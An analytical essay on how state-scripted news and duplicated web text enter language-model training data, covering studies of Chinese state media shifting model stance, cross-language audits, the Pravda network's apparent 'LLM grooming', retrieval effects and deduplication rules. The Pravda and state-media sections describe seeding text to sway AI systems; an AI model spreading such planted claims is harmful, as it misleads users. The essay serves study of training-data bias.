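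Stock phrases could also come from many documents that the government never scripted. Waight and colleagues therefore tested the five models on three-sentence passages from 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. The models reproduced a passage in 50 attempts, about 0.15% of the total. Claude 3 Opus accounted for 26 of these. Some of the passages were formulaic, such as Xi Jinping's condolences after the explosion in Beirut, so a model might have completed them without memorizing the article. Others contained details that would be hard to guess, such as the new interest rates that China's central bank announced in May 2015.

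The researchers later repeated the test on ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on their project site, they changed the instructions because some of these models responded with English commentary instead of continuing the Chinese text. They also allowed longer responses. These changes could partly explain any difference between the older and newer models' results.

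### Training a model on scripted news

A model can memorize official phrases without giving answers that agree with them. To test for a change of stance, the third study trained Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on more Chinese text. Llama 2's original training data contained very little Chinese, so there was little earlier Chinese text to offset the effect of the new text.

Waight and colleagues trained separate versions on three kinds of text:

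- scripted news articles;
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length;
- general Chinese web pages from CulturaX, matched by length and with little or no overlap with state-coordinated media.

The researchers trained each version on up to 64,000 examples of at most 512 tokens, then gave all of them the same post-training, mostly in English. They asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a Llama 2 model that had received only the post-training, and chose the answer more favourable to China.

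After only 6,400 examples, or at most 3.3 million tokens, the version trained on scripted news gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, compared with about 50% if training had changed nothing. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect.

For example, when asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on general web pages both answered yes. The version trained on unscripted news answered no but described a hybrid system. The version trained on scripts also answered no, and called China a democratic country whose socialist system reflects "people's democracy".

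A score of 80% measures how often the answer changed in China's favour, not by how much, so many tiny changes could produce it. When GPT-4o instead rated each answer on its own, scripted news still produced more favourable answers than the other texts. The main results also held in Llama 3.1, a later model with 8 billion parameters.

Training the model on scripts in simplified Chinese also shifted its answers in other languages, most in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and somewhat less in Korean. These languages share some written characters, and therefore tokens, with simplified Chinese. English answers also became more favourable, but less than Chinese answers did.

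The effect was probably larger than it would be in ordinary pretraining, because the model trained on the new articles after everything else. The researchers urge caution for this reason in Good Authority. When they translated the post-training examples into Chinese without otherwise changing their content, the shift towards China became smaller. A commercial assistant with extensive Chinese post-training might therefore show less of the effect than Llama 2 did.

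### Was it the repeated wording?

This research comes closest to testing the effect of repetition when it compares scripted and unscripted news. The two sets contained the same number of articles, all from state-controlled newspapers and on broadly similar subjects. But many newspapers print nearly the same text when the news is scripted.

The researchers removed duplicates from both sets before training, but many near-copies of the scripts remained. Of the 41,517 scripted articles, 6,499 were versions of 1,788 scripts that at least 30 newspapers had printed on one day, an average of 3.6 versions per script. The articles came from a sample of about a tenth of the newspaper collection, in which a script with 30 to 46 reprints would have roughly three to five versions before deduplication. Deduplication therefore seems to have removed few near-copies.

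Llama 2 thus trained on several versions of many scripts, and its stance shifted more than it did after training on unscripted news. The larger shift is consistent with an effect of repeated wording. It also shows that a model's stance can change after training on text with many near-copies. This was not obvious from the experiments with invented biographies, in which models trained on one wording could rarely use the facts.

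But the scripts also differed in content. The government chooses which events to script and how to describe them, so scripted articles are likely to be more favourable to it than a newspaper's own reporting. Matching by topic only partly corrects for this, because the categories were as broad as "local politics". A script about a Party congress might have been paired with a report on a county's road repairs. The unscripted set may also have contained several versions of the same ordinary wire story, and the researchers did not report how much repetition it had.

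Training on one version of each script, with other scripts added to keep the amount of text the same, would separate these explanations better. If the shift were just as large, the content of the scripts would explain it. If it were smaller, the near-copies would have added to the original shift.

### Asking the same question in Chinese and English

Researchers can't retrain commercial models without state media, so the fourth study compared the models' answers in different languages. A model's Chinese answers should depend more on Chinese training text than its English answers do. If state media influences the model, its answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

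Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, then asked nine research assistants which answer in each pair was more favourable to the leader, institution or country in question. For questions about China, they chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75% of the time. For other countries, they chose it 53% of the time, which was not distinguishable from chance.

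The average for other countries hid some differences between them. In a larger test with language models as judges, Chinese answers were often also more favourable to Russia and North Korea, but showed no clear pattern for English-speaking countries. On questions about China, the judges preferred the Chinese answer in 69% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude 3 Opus. Of each company's two models, the larger had the larger gap. Using human ratings to correct for the judges' errors barely changed the results.

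The fifth study replaced the researchers' questions with ones that users had asked. It used 822 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

In WildChat, only 30% of the Chinese-language political requests sought information or an opinion. Half asked ChatGPT to write something, usually for school or work. A favourable slant could therefore reach readers through an essay whose writer never asked for the model's view.

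These audits used models from 2023 and 2024, which are now several generations old. On their project site, Waight and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models, which tended to be even more positive about China when answering in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was strongly favourable to China in both languages, so a small gap between languages isn't evidence that a model is neutral.

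### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the press caused the gap between Chinese and English answers, similar gaps should appear in other countries. The sixth study covered 37 countries, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Poland and Norway, where at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language live. This made a single country's media more likely to dominate the training text in each language. Waight and colleagues asked four models about each country's leaders, institutions and government, in English and in the national language.

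Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable than the English ones. In countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were about as favourable as the English ones or slightly less so. The pattern mostly held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language instead of English. It disappeared when they asked about the United States and China in each language, so the models weren't simply more positive in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

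This is a correlation across countries that differ in many other ways. For example, developers probably give models less post-training in Turkmen than in Polish, which could leave more of the pretraining text's slant in the answers. The training text would still matter in that case, but the size of the gap would depend on post-training as well as press freedom.

### Tone, censorship and ordinary differences between languages

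Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each study's results could have other explanations, but argue that state media control best explains all six together. That conclusion is reasonable, but it covers several ways a state can influence text, and repetition is only one of them.

The articles' tone is the simplest alternative explanation. If almost every article about a leader is admiring, a model will learn to write admiringly about that leader even if no two articles share a sentence. The unscripted news in the third study also made Llama 2 more favourable, although it lacked the scripts' coordinated wording.

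Censorship can have the same effect as copying. Suppose 600 Chinese web pages praise a policy and 400 criticise it. A model that matched these frequencies would praise the policy 60% of the time. If censors removed 300 of the critical pages, favourable pages would make up 600 of the remaining 700, or 86%. Adding 1,800 copies of a favourable article to the original 1,000 pages would produce the same share. Deduplication could remove those copies, but it couldn't restore the deleted pages.

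The audits of commercial models can't separate the effect of promoting text from the effect of censoring it, because China does both. In the third study, each version of the model was trained on the same amount of new text, so the effect of scripted news didn't depend on removing anything from the model's earlier training data. But the scripts presumably contained little criticism of the government.

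People who write in Chinese may also hold different views from people who write in English, without any direction from the state. The third study partly supports this explanation, since even general Chinese web pages made Llama 2's answers more favourable. Those pages included no close matches to state-coordinated media, but they could still reflect censorship, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the difference would exist under a free press.

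There is therefore strong evidence that official text reaches training corpora and can change a model's stance, but much weaker evidence that having many copies of the text increases its influence. Deleting near-copies of scripts might reduce the slant only slightly if most of the slant comes from stock phrases, uniformly positive coverage or missing criticism.

### State media's share of the web in each language

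China's scripts are part of a much larger body of government-backed news. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2. Their definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as outlets whose content a government controls. The table shows some of the languages with the largest shares.

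| Language | Share of all pages from state media | Share of state media pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

State media's share is largest mainly in languages with little other text online. It is only 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese, although both have many state media pages. A government can therefore have more influence on the text available in a language by publishing a few thousand articles in a rarely used one than by publishing far more in a common one.

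The Chinese figure is much lower than the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX, probably because the teams counted differently. Li and colleagues identified pages by the outlet that published them, while Waight and colleagues searched for shared wording anywhere on the web. Since only about 12% of the matches in CulturaX came from known government or news sites, a count by outlet would probably miss most of the recirculated text. The same problem may affect other languages, so the shares in the table could underestimate how much text originated with state media.

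About half of the articles in this collection are extra copies, because FineWeb's developers deduplicated each crawl snapshot separately. Li and colleagues estimate that deduplicating the whole corpus would leave 58 million articles. Removing the extra copies wouldn't necessarily lower state media's share of the corpus, because other pages also recur across snapshots.

The mix of outlets has changed too. Controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, with outlets classified by their 2025 status throughout. Over the same period, state media fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages. Controlled outlets therefore rose only from about 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change after 2024 to independent publishers blocking web crawlers. A viewpoint can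 thus gain a larger share of a category of text when publishers with other views withdraw, even if its own publishers add almost nothing.

### Training and live search

State media can also reach an assistant's answer without being in its training data. Many assistants now use retrieval, which means they search the web when a user asks a question, add the pages they find to the prompt and base the answer on them.

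During training, every copy of a text that survives deduplication contributes to the model's loss, but when an assistant answers from search results, it uses only a few pages. A single article can therefore determine the answer if it ranks first, and low-ranked copies have no effect, however many there are. Duplication increases a text's influence on the answer mainly by giving it more chances to appear in the results or by filling several of the top places.

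Availability also affects which pages an assistant finds. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank, argued in a March 2026 memo that chatbots often direct users to state media because it is free. Many established Western news organisations put their articles behind paywalls or block AI companies' crawlers.

Li and colleagues tested retrieval by asking four models 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to. They varied which state media the models could retrieve, across 16 combinations of model and source. Agreement with Wikipedia fell in eight of these, rose in two and stayed about the same in six. When a model retrieved articles only from the country associated with the question's language, its answers in different languages diverged more. Retrieving articles from all the countries that claimed a territory made the answers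 more consistent but did not increase their agreement with Wikipedia.

The divergence was greatest when models retrieved a country's English-language state media, which mostly targets foreign readers. Those articles may have been more one-sided, or the models may have relied more on English text. Either way, retrieval changed the answers without changing the models' parameters, so the experiment provides no evidence about training.

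The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources in many languages. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024 but has few human readers, so some researchers suspect that its operators want AI systems to absorb the text, a tactic known as LLM grooming. The network has caused disagreement partly because its critics and people who defend chatbots often discuss training and retrieval together.

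NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots in early 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their responses. Some also cited the network's articles as sources.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported much lower rates in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025). The four chatbots they tested repeated false claims in 5% of responses and referred to the network's sites in 8%. References were more likely on narrow subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. The researchers concluded that these gaps in search results, or data voids, explained the references better than successful grooming did.

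The choice of questions probably explains part of the difference. NewsGuard tested claims that the network had promoted, and some of its prompts treated a claim as true or asked for an article supporting it. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but it can't estimate how often ordinary users receive false answers. The lower rate in the later audit also depends on the questions and chatbots its researchers chose.

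A chatbot's link to a Pravda article is strong evidence that it retrieved that page, but not that the network's millions of articles changed the model during training. To test for a training effect, researchers would need to ask the same questions with web search turned off and compare otherwise similar models trained with and without the network's pages. Public audits of chatbots that can search the web don't provide this comparison.

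The two routes also need different remedies. A developer can block a website from search results, and the model's next answer will not draw on it. But blocking the website does not remove a claim the model has already learned from its pretraining corpus, and copies of the claim on other sites may enter the next corpus.

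## Deduplication rules: how they set a text's weight, and whether they change a model's biases

How much influence a text gains from its copies depends on the developer's deduplication rule. In effect, the rule gives each text a weight, the number of times the model trains on it. Some developers delete copies only within each crawl snapshot, while others delete them across the whole dataset and then repeat the texts that had the most copies. The same opinion column can make up most of the text on an issue under one rule and almost none of it under another.

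### Why FineWeb keeps copies from different snapshots

Penedo and colleagues, who built FineWeb, first tried global deduplication, which compares pages across all 96 snapshots. They started with the newest snapshot and worked backwards, removing pages that matched ones in newer snapshots. This reduced the corpus from about 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion, and removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots. But a model trained on the result scored only slightly higher on benchmarks than one trained with all the duplicates, and far lower than one trained on RefinedWeb, an earlier corpus.

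To find out why, they trained two models on text from a late-2013 snapshot. One used the 31 billion tokens that global deduplication had kept. The other used 171 billion tokens that remained from the deleted text after duplicates within that snapshot were removed. The model trained on the deleted text performed better. The kept text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

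The likely reason is that good pages tend to stay online, so the crawler collects them repeatedly. Global deduplication kept the newest copy of such a page and deleted the 2013 copy, so the pages left from 2013 were mostly ones that never appeared again. Across the whole corpus, a reference page found in 50 snapshots now had the same weight as a spam page found in one, so spam made up a larger share of the text.

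Penedo and colleagues then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and matched RefinedWeb's performance. They suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of pages, and that removing duplicates from clusters of fewer than about 100 pages can do harm. They also tried four lighter ways of removing duplicates across snapshots, such as keeping one page per web address, but all four made the models worse.

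These models trained on very little repeated text, because each used a random sample of 350 billion of the 20 trillion tokens. A page with 20 copies in the full dataset had only about a 30% chance of appearing in the sample at all. The experiment therefore shows that pages with many copies are better training text on average, but it doesn't show that a model benefits from training on the same page many times.

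### Deleting copies, then repeating text on purpose

The developers of *K2-V2* deleted duplicates across all 99 of their snapshots, but recorded how many copies each web document had. They then gave more weight to documents with more copies:

| Copies found | Weight in training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 5 | 3 |
| 6 to 100 | 5 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 8 |
| More than 1,000 | 10 |

They treat the number of copies as an indirect sign of quality, and chose the weights by judgement with the help of small experiments. Under the rule, a document with 2,000 copies has ten times the weight of a unique one, rather than 2,000 times. The two highest weights affect little text, since English web pages with more than 100 copies make up about 0.3% of the training data, according to the published data mix. Moderate duplication matters much more, because about 65% of the English web text in the mix comes from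 documents that had at least one duplicate.

Synthetic data gives some documents further weight. The K2-V2 team selected well-written, well-formatted web pages, had another model write questions and answers about each one, and added these to the end of the page. These documents make up about 16% of the mix, and roughly three-quarters of that comes from pages that had duplicates. A widely reprinted column could therefore appear several times as plain text and again with questions and answers. The experiments with invented biographies suggest that question-and-answer text helps a model use what it has learned, so the extra versions might have more effect than plain copies.

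In *FineWeb2*, which describes a corpus covering more than 1,000 languages, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) object to hand-picked weights of this kind because smaller corpora have smaller clusters, so weights chosen for English may not suit other languages. They also found that the most heavily duplicated documents are usually of lower quality, which suggests that developers should repeat them less, not more.

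Their alternative bases the weights on quality filters. They deduplicate each language globally, record the size of each cluster, and measure the share of documents the filters remove at each cluster size. In French and most other languages they checked, the filters removed the largest shares of unique documents and of very heavily duplicated ones. The cluster size with the lowest removal rate gets a weight of 10, sizes with removal rates above the overall average get a weight of 1, and the rest fall in between. Repeating documents according to these weights generally improved benchmark scores.

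But the filters check features such as punctuation, repeated lines and common words. A professionally written press release would pass these tests as easily as an independent essay, so a weight based on these tests does not measure how many people hold the view expressed.

Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026), in *Fine PT-PT Web*, describe a corpus of 41 billion tokens of European Portuguese taken from Portugal's national web archive. They give documents from larger clusters of duplicates higher weights, with a cap for very large clusters. They store each weight alongside its document, so whoever trains a model on the corpus can apply the weights or ignore them.

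*Olmo 3* takes the opposite approach and discards the number of copies. After exact matching and MinHash, its developers also search inside pages for passages of at least 500 bytes (roughly 80 words) that occur more than once, and delete the extra occurrences. They then sort the remaining web documents into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality to repeat the best ones.

The quality score comes from a classifier trained to distinguish ordinary web pages from text such as conversations with AI assistants and simple explanations written by Reddit users. A column therefore gains weight by resembling a helpful answer, regardless of how many outlets printed it. This removes the direct advantage of syndication, but it may favour viewpoints whose supporters write in an explanatory style.

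### Popular documents help, but repeating them may not

Duplication can make a document more likely to be in the training data, and it can also make the model train on that document repeatedly. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) separated these two effects. The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline, the corpus in which about 85% of documents are duplicates, and chose the text in several ways. The table shows each model's average score on 22 tasks and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25.

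| How they chose the text | Average of 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Whole duplicate clusters, with every copy | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| One copy of every document, then a random sample | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| A random sample of all documents, copies included | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| One copy of each document that had at least seven | 45.8 | 40.0 |

The random sample of all documents favoured widely copied ones but rarely included the same one twice. It produced a better model than a sample in which every distinct document had an equal chance of being chosen. Keeping whole clusters, which made the model train on the same text many times, gave the worst result. The number of copies was therefore useful for choosing documents, but training on every copy did harm. The best method chose documents that ranked highly both for their number of copies and on a quality classifier, and used each one once. The resulting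 model scored 46.1 on the 22 tasks and 46.0 on MMLU.

Repeating good text can still be better than adding worse text. DCLM-Baseline is the tenth of a larger corpus that a classifier rated highest. Fang and colleagues found that ten passes over this tenth produced a better model than one pass over the whole corpus, if they adjusted a training setting that limits how large the model's parameters grow.

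A policy like this could affect a model's opinions more than deduplication does. It multiplies the weight of the selected documents by ten and removes the rest, so if the classifier gives low scores to the way one side usually writes, most of that side's text is lost. Fang and colleagues didn't test for this, but they warn that repeating or resampling data can contribute to biases and advise developers to check for them.

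### One column under five rules

An example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Suppose a column supporting a tax on sugary drinks appears on 300 websites, each in 20 crawl snapshots. Suppose also that 300 people each write their own essay against the tax, and each essay appears on one site, in five snapshots.

A text that appears on s sites, each captured in t snapshots, has s × t copies. Without deduplication, its weight is s × t. Deduplicating within each snapshot leaves t copies, and deduplicating globally leaves one. K2-V2's rule converts s × t into a weight between 1 and 10.

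The sugar-tax column therefore starts with 6,000 copies, and the essays start with 1,500 in total. The table shows what remains under each rule. Its last column assumes that each site surrounds the sugar-tax column with so much other text that MinHash can't match pages from different sites.

| Rule | Weight of the column | Total weight of the essays | Column's share | Share if MinHash can't match different sites |
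|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deduplication | 6,000 | 1,500 | 80% | 80% |
| Within each snapshot (FineWeb) | 20 | 1,500 | 1.3% | 80% |
| Across the whole corpus | 1 | 300 | 0.33% | 50% |
| K2-V2's weights | 10 | 900 | 1.1% | 63% |
| Olmo 3, before it repeats the best text | About 25 | 300 | 8% | 16% |

These figures assume that:

- all the documents are the same length and pass the quality filters;
- a site's page doesn't change between snapshots, so the software always matches its copies;
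- in the main case, the software also matches every pair of sites that carry the column;
- K2-V2's developers counted every copy;
- different sites' versions of the column differ slightly, so exact matching can't link them;
- Olmo 3's developers divided the documents at random into the 32 parts they used for MinHash and the 57 they used for repeated passages.

The assumption about K2-V2 is doubtful, because its developers searched for exact duplicates before they counted clusters. If that search had removed every exact copy, each essay would count as unique and have a weight of 1, and the column would have 300 versions and a weight of 8. The column's share would then rise from 1.1% to 2.6%.

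The columnist is one of 301 authors, or 0.33%, and only global deduplication gives the column exactly that share. A rule like FineWeb2's could give it a smaller one. If clusters of five had a weight of 5 and clusters of 6,000 had a weight of 1, each essay would have five times the column's weight, and the column's share would be 0.07%.

In this example, failing to recognise copies affects the column's share more than the choice of deduplication rule does. When the software recognises the copies, every rule reduces that share to 8% or less. When MinHash can't match copies across sites, deduplicating within snapshots removes nothing, because each snapshot contains only one page from each site. Global deduplication keeps one page per site, so the column has as much weight as all 300 essays together. K2-V2's rule gives each site's version a weight of 5, for a total of 1,500.

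Olmo 3's method works best in this case because its last step looks for repeated passages within pages, regardless of the surrounding text. This step never compares passages in different parts of the corpus, so about 57 copies of the column would survive, one for each part. For the same reason, it gives the column a higher share than the other rules do when matching is easy.

All of these are shares of the training text, not predictions of how often a model would support the tax.

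### Tests of deduplication and bias

One large experiment has directly tested whether deduplication changes a model's biases, but it used images. Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *FairDeDup*, trained models to match pictures with captions, using LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. One model trained on all the images they could still download. Another trained on half of them, after SemDeDup had removed images with similar embeddings. A third trained on a half chosen by their own method, FairDeDup, which works like SemDeDup but favours groups of people who are poorly represented among the images kept so far when it chooses which image to keep from a set of duplicates.

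Deduplication barely affected accuracy on standard tests. The researchers then asked the models to identify people's roles, such as nurse or dancer, in photographs. For each role, they compared a model's accuracy on two groups of people. The table shows the average gap across 52 roles and the largest gap for any one role, both in percentage points.

| Groups compared | All images | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
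|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine appearance, average | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| The same, largest gap | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Lighter and darker skin, average | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| The same, largest gap | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and younger people, average | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| The same, largest gap | 26.8 | 23.0 | 22.5 |
| Middle-aged and older people, average | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
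| The same, largest gap | 25.2 | 24.8 | 15.3 |

With SemDeDup, both measures of the gender gap grew. The results for skin tone were mixed, and the age gaps shrank slightly.

A second test, in which the models searched for photographs matching captions such as "a photo of a smart person", gave similar results. The favoured gender appeared roughly 13% more often than its share of the photographs in models trained on all the images, and roughly 17% more often after SemDeDup. For race, the most favoured group's advantage shrank after SemDeDup, but the most disadvantaged group did worse.

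Slyman and colleagues looked for a cause by applying both methods to a smaller set of labelled photographs. After SemDeDup, the share showing people who were feminine, non-binary or in another minority gender category fell from 32.9% to 31.9%. The shares for minority skin tones and age groups also fell by about one percentage point. FairDeDup reversed part of each drop. Deduplication can therefore remove more images of one group than another without using information about them, although these shifts were small.

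Comparing models trained on all the images with models trained on half of them doesn't isolate the effect of deduplication. Each model made 16 passes over its own data, so the models trained on half the images also had half as much training. A model trained on a random half would have shown how much of the change came from this. The comparison between SemDeDup and FairDeDup avoids the problem because the two models trained on the same amount of data and differed only in which images were kept. Even so, the largest gender gap was 34.6 points with SemDeDup and 29.8 with FairDeDup.

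This suggests that the choice of which copy to keep can matter, as well as the number kept. FineWeb's developers keep one at random, Olmo 3's keep the most recently crawled page, and K2-V2's prefer curated sources and then newer pages. The choice makes no difference when the copies of a column are identical. But if an embedding-based method grouped columns for and against the sugar tax as duplicates, the choice would determine which opinion stayed in the corpus.

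*Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (Belem, Seshadri and colleagues, 2024) tested 28 language models for gender bias, including Pythia models trained with and without deduplication. The test used pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here". A model counted as neutral on a pair if it made neither sentence more than 1.65 times as probable as the other. The models were neutral on only 9% to 41% of pairs, and deduplication had no consistent effect.

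This is weak evidence that deduplication leaves bias unchanged, partly because the deduplicated models made an extra half-pass through their data, which is visible in the training curves in *Pythia* (2023). Belem and colleagues also chose sentences without words that the Pile associates with one gender. That is a sensible way to look for hidden bias, but such sentences may be among the least likely to reveal a change in how often the corpus connects, say, nurses with women.

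Neither experiment measured a model's opinions on contested questions. Corpora with very different deduplication rules have similar political profiles, which suggests that any effect of the rules on broad left-right balance is small. But the corpora also differed in other ways, and the comparison couldn't separate those differences from the effect of the rules.

A better test may already be possible without training new models. Penedo and colleagues released the models from their FineWeb experiments, including ones trained on text with no deduplication, global deduplication and deduplication within each snapshot. The models share the same design and have 1.7 billion parameters. For each version of the data, two models were trained on different random samples. Researchers could compare the probabilities that the models give to opposing political statements, and use the differences within each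 pair to estimate how much of the variation is due to chance.

The experiment could detect a shift on issues with a lot of heavily duplicated text, but a single column would probably have too little effect to measure. In a sample of 350 billion tokens, the sugar-tax column would appear about 58 times without deduplication and probably not at all under the other two rules. The models are also too small to give reliable answers in conversation.

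### What developers measure and what they disclose

Developers usually choose a deduplication rule because it improves benchmark scores or saves computing power. Penedo and colleagues judged FineWeb's rules using eight tests of common sense, reading and school knowledge. They chose tests that gave stable results for small models, which is reasonable for comparing corpora, but none of them measures political opinions. They also examined FineWeb itself for bias and found that words such as "man" and "Christian" were more common than words for other genders and religions, but didn't report whether different deduplication rules changed this. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't measure bias or diversity.

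Olmo 3's developers used a broader set of 43 tasks, but these cover mathematics, programming, science and question answering. To set each topic's weight, the developers trained many tiny models on different mixtures, measured how well each predicted the answers to benchmark tasks, and calculated the best combination. Politics is one of the 24 topics, so its share of the web text depends partly on how much political writing helps a model with tasks such as mathematics and programming. The developers can set this share without considering which views the political writing expresses.

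Developers may never have considered that the deduplication rule could affect a model's opinions, and they have little evidence that it does, so the rule isn't necessarily a hidden political choice. But an unmeasured side effect can persist through many versions of a corpus, especially if other developers copy the method.

Outsiders can check deduplication rules only if they know them in detail. The three open projects describe how they searched for copies, which parts of the corpus they searched, and which copy they kept. Reports on closed models usually give much less detail. Penedo and colleagues note that GPT-3's developers disclosed using MinHash, while the description of GPT-2's training data mentions deduplication without specifying the method.

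A deduplication method's settings affect which copies it finds, so the method's name alone isn't enough to determine a text's weight. RefinedWeb and FineWeb both used MinHash, but FineWeb's settings detect 56% of page pairs with a Jaccard similarity of 0.7, while RefinedWeb's detect about 30%. At a similarity of 0.8, FineWeb's detect 92% and RefinedWeb's over 99%. In the sugar-tax example, every rule except the first counts as deduplication, yet the column's share ranges from 0.33% to 80%.

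A useful disclosure would therefore state the unit of comparison, the similarity settings, whether the search covered the whole corpus, which copy the developer kept, and how often the model trained on each document after deduplication. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using an official template. Readers could not work out the column's weight from a summary that only listed sources, because the same sources produce every row of the table.

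Developers could also publish how the weights affect political text. K2-V2's report already breaks down its training mix by number of copies, so its developers could label a sample from each group by political stance. If widely copied documents leaned differently from unique ones, the choice of weights would affect the corpus's political balance.

### Should a reprint count?

The strongest reason to deduplicate opinion writing is that a reprint usually adds no independent support. The 300 sites that carry the sugar-tax column all repeat one person's argument and one set of evidence. Giving the column 80% of the text rewards wide distribution, which an organisation with enough money could buy for any opinion. Deduplication also makes a model much less likely to recite the column and leaves more of the training budget for other texts.

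On the other hand, an editor who reprints a column has judged it worth reprinting. The results from FineWeb and from Fang and colleagues show that pages with many copies are, on average, more useful for training. Some texts, such as constitutions, court rulings and famous speeches, also have many copies because they matter to the public. If a model trained on a constitution no more often than on an advertisement, its training data would misrepresent what people read and discuss.

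But the benchmark evidence is about whether a document teaches useful knowledge and skills, and doesn't show that the most reprinted side of an argument is more likely to be right. An editor may choose a column because it is well written, cheap or popular with local readers, and a government may order newspapers to print a text. We can't tell from the number of copies alone why a text was reprinted.

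Global deduplication isn't neutral either, because it counts distinct texts, not people. If one activist wrote 50 essays against the sugar tax, all 50 would survive, and so would 50 versions of a single essay that a language model had reworded. Deleting exact copies therefore stops syndication from adding to a view's weight, but writing or generating many versions still adds to it. Weighting by author would come closer to counting independent opinions, but web pages often don't identify their authors reliably.

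Developers could use the number of copies to help decide whether to include a document in the corpus, then train on it only once, as in the best-performing method that Fang and colleagues tested. The sugar-tax column would be more likely to get in because 300 sites had published it, but it would then have the same weight as any essay against the tax. This would probably work well for commentary, where repetition could exaggerate support for a view. For a constitution or a court ruling, a developer might reasonably allow more repetition, because knowing the exact wording is useful and the number of copies doesn't represent a number of supporters.
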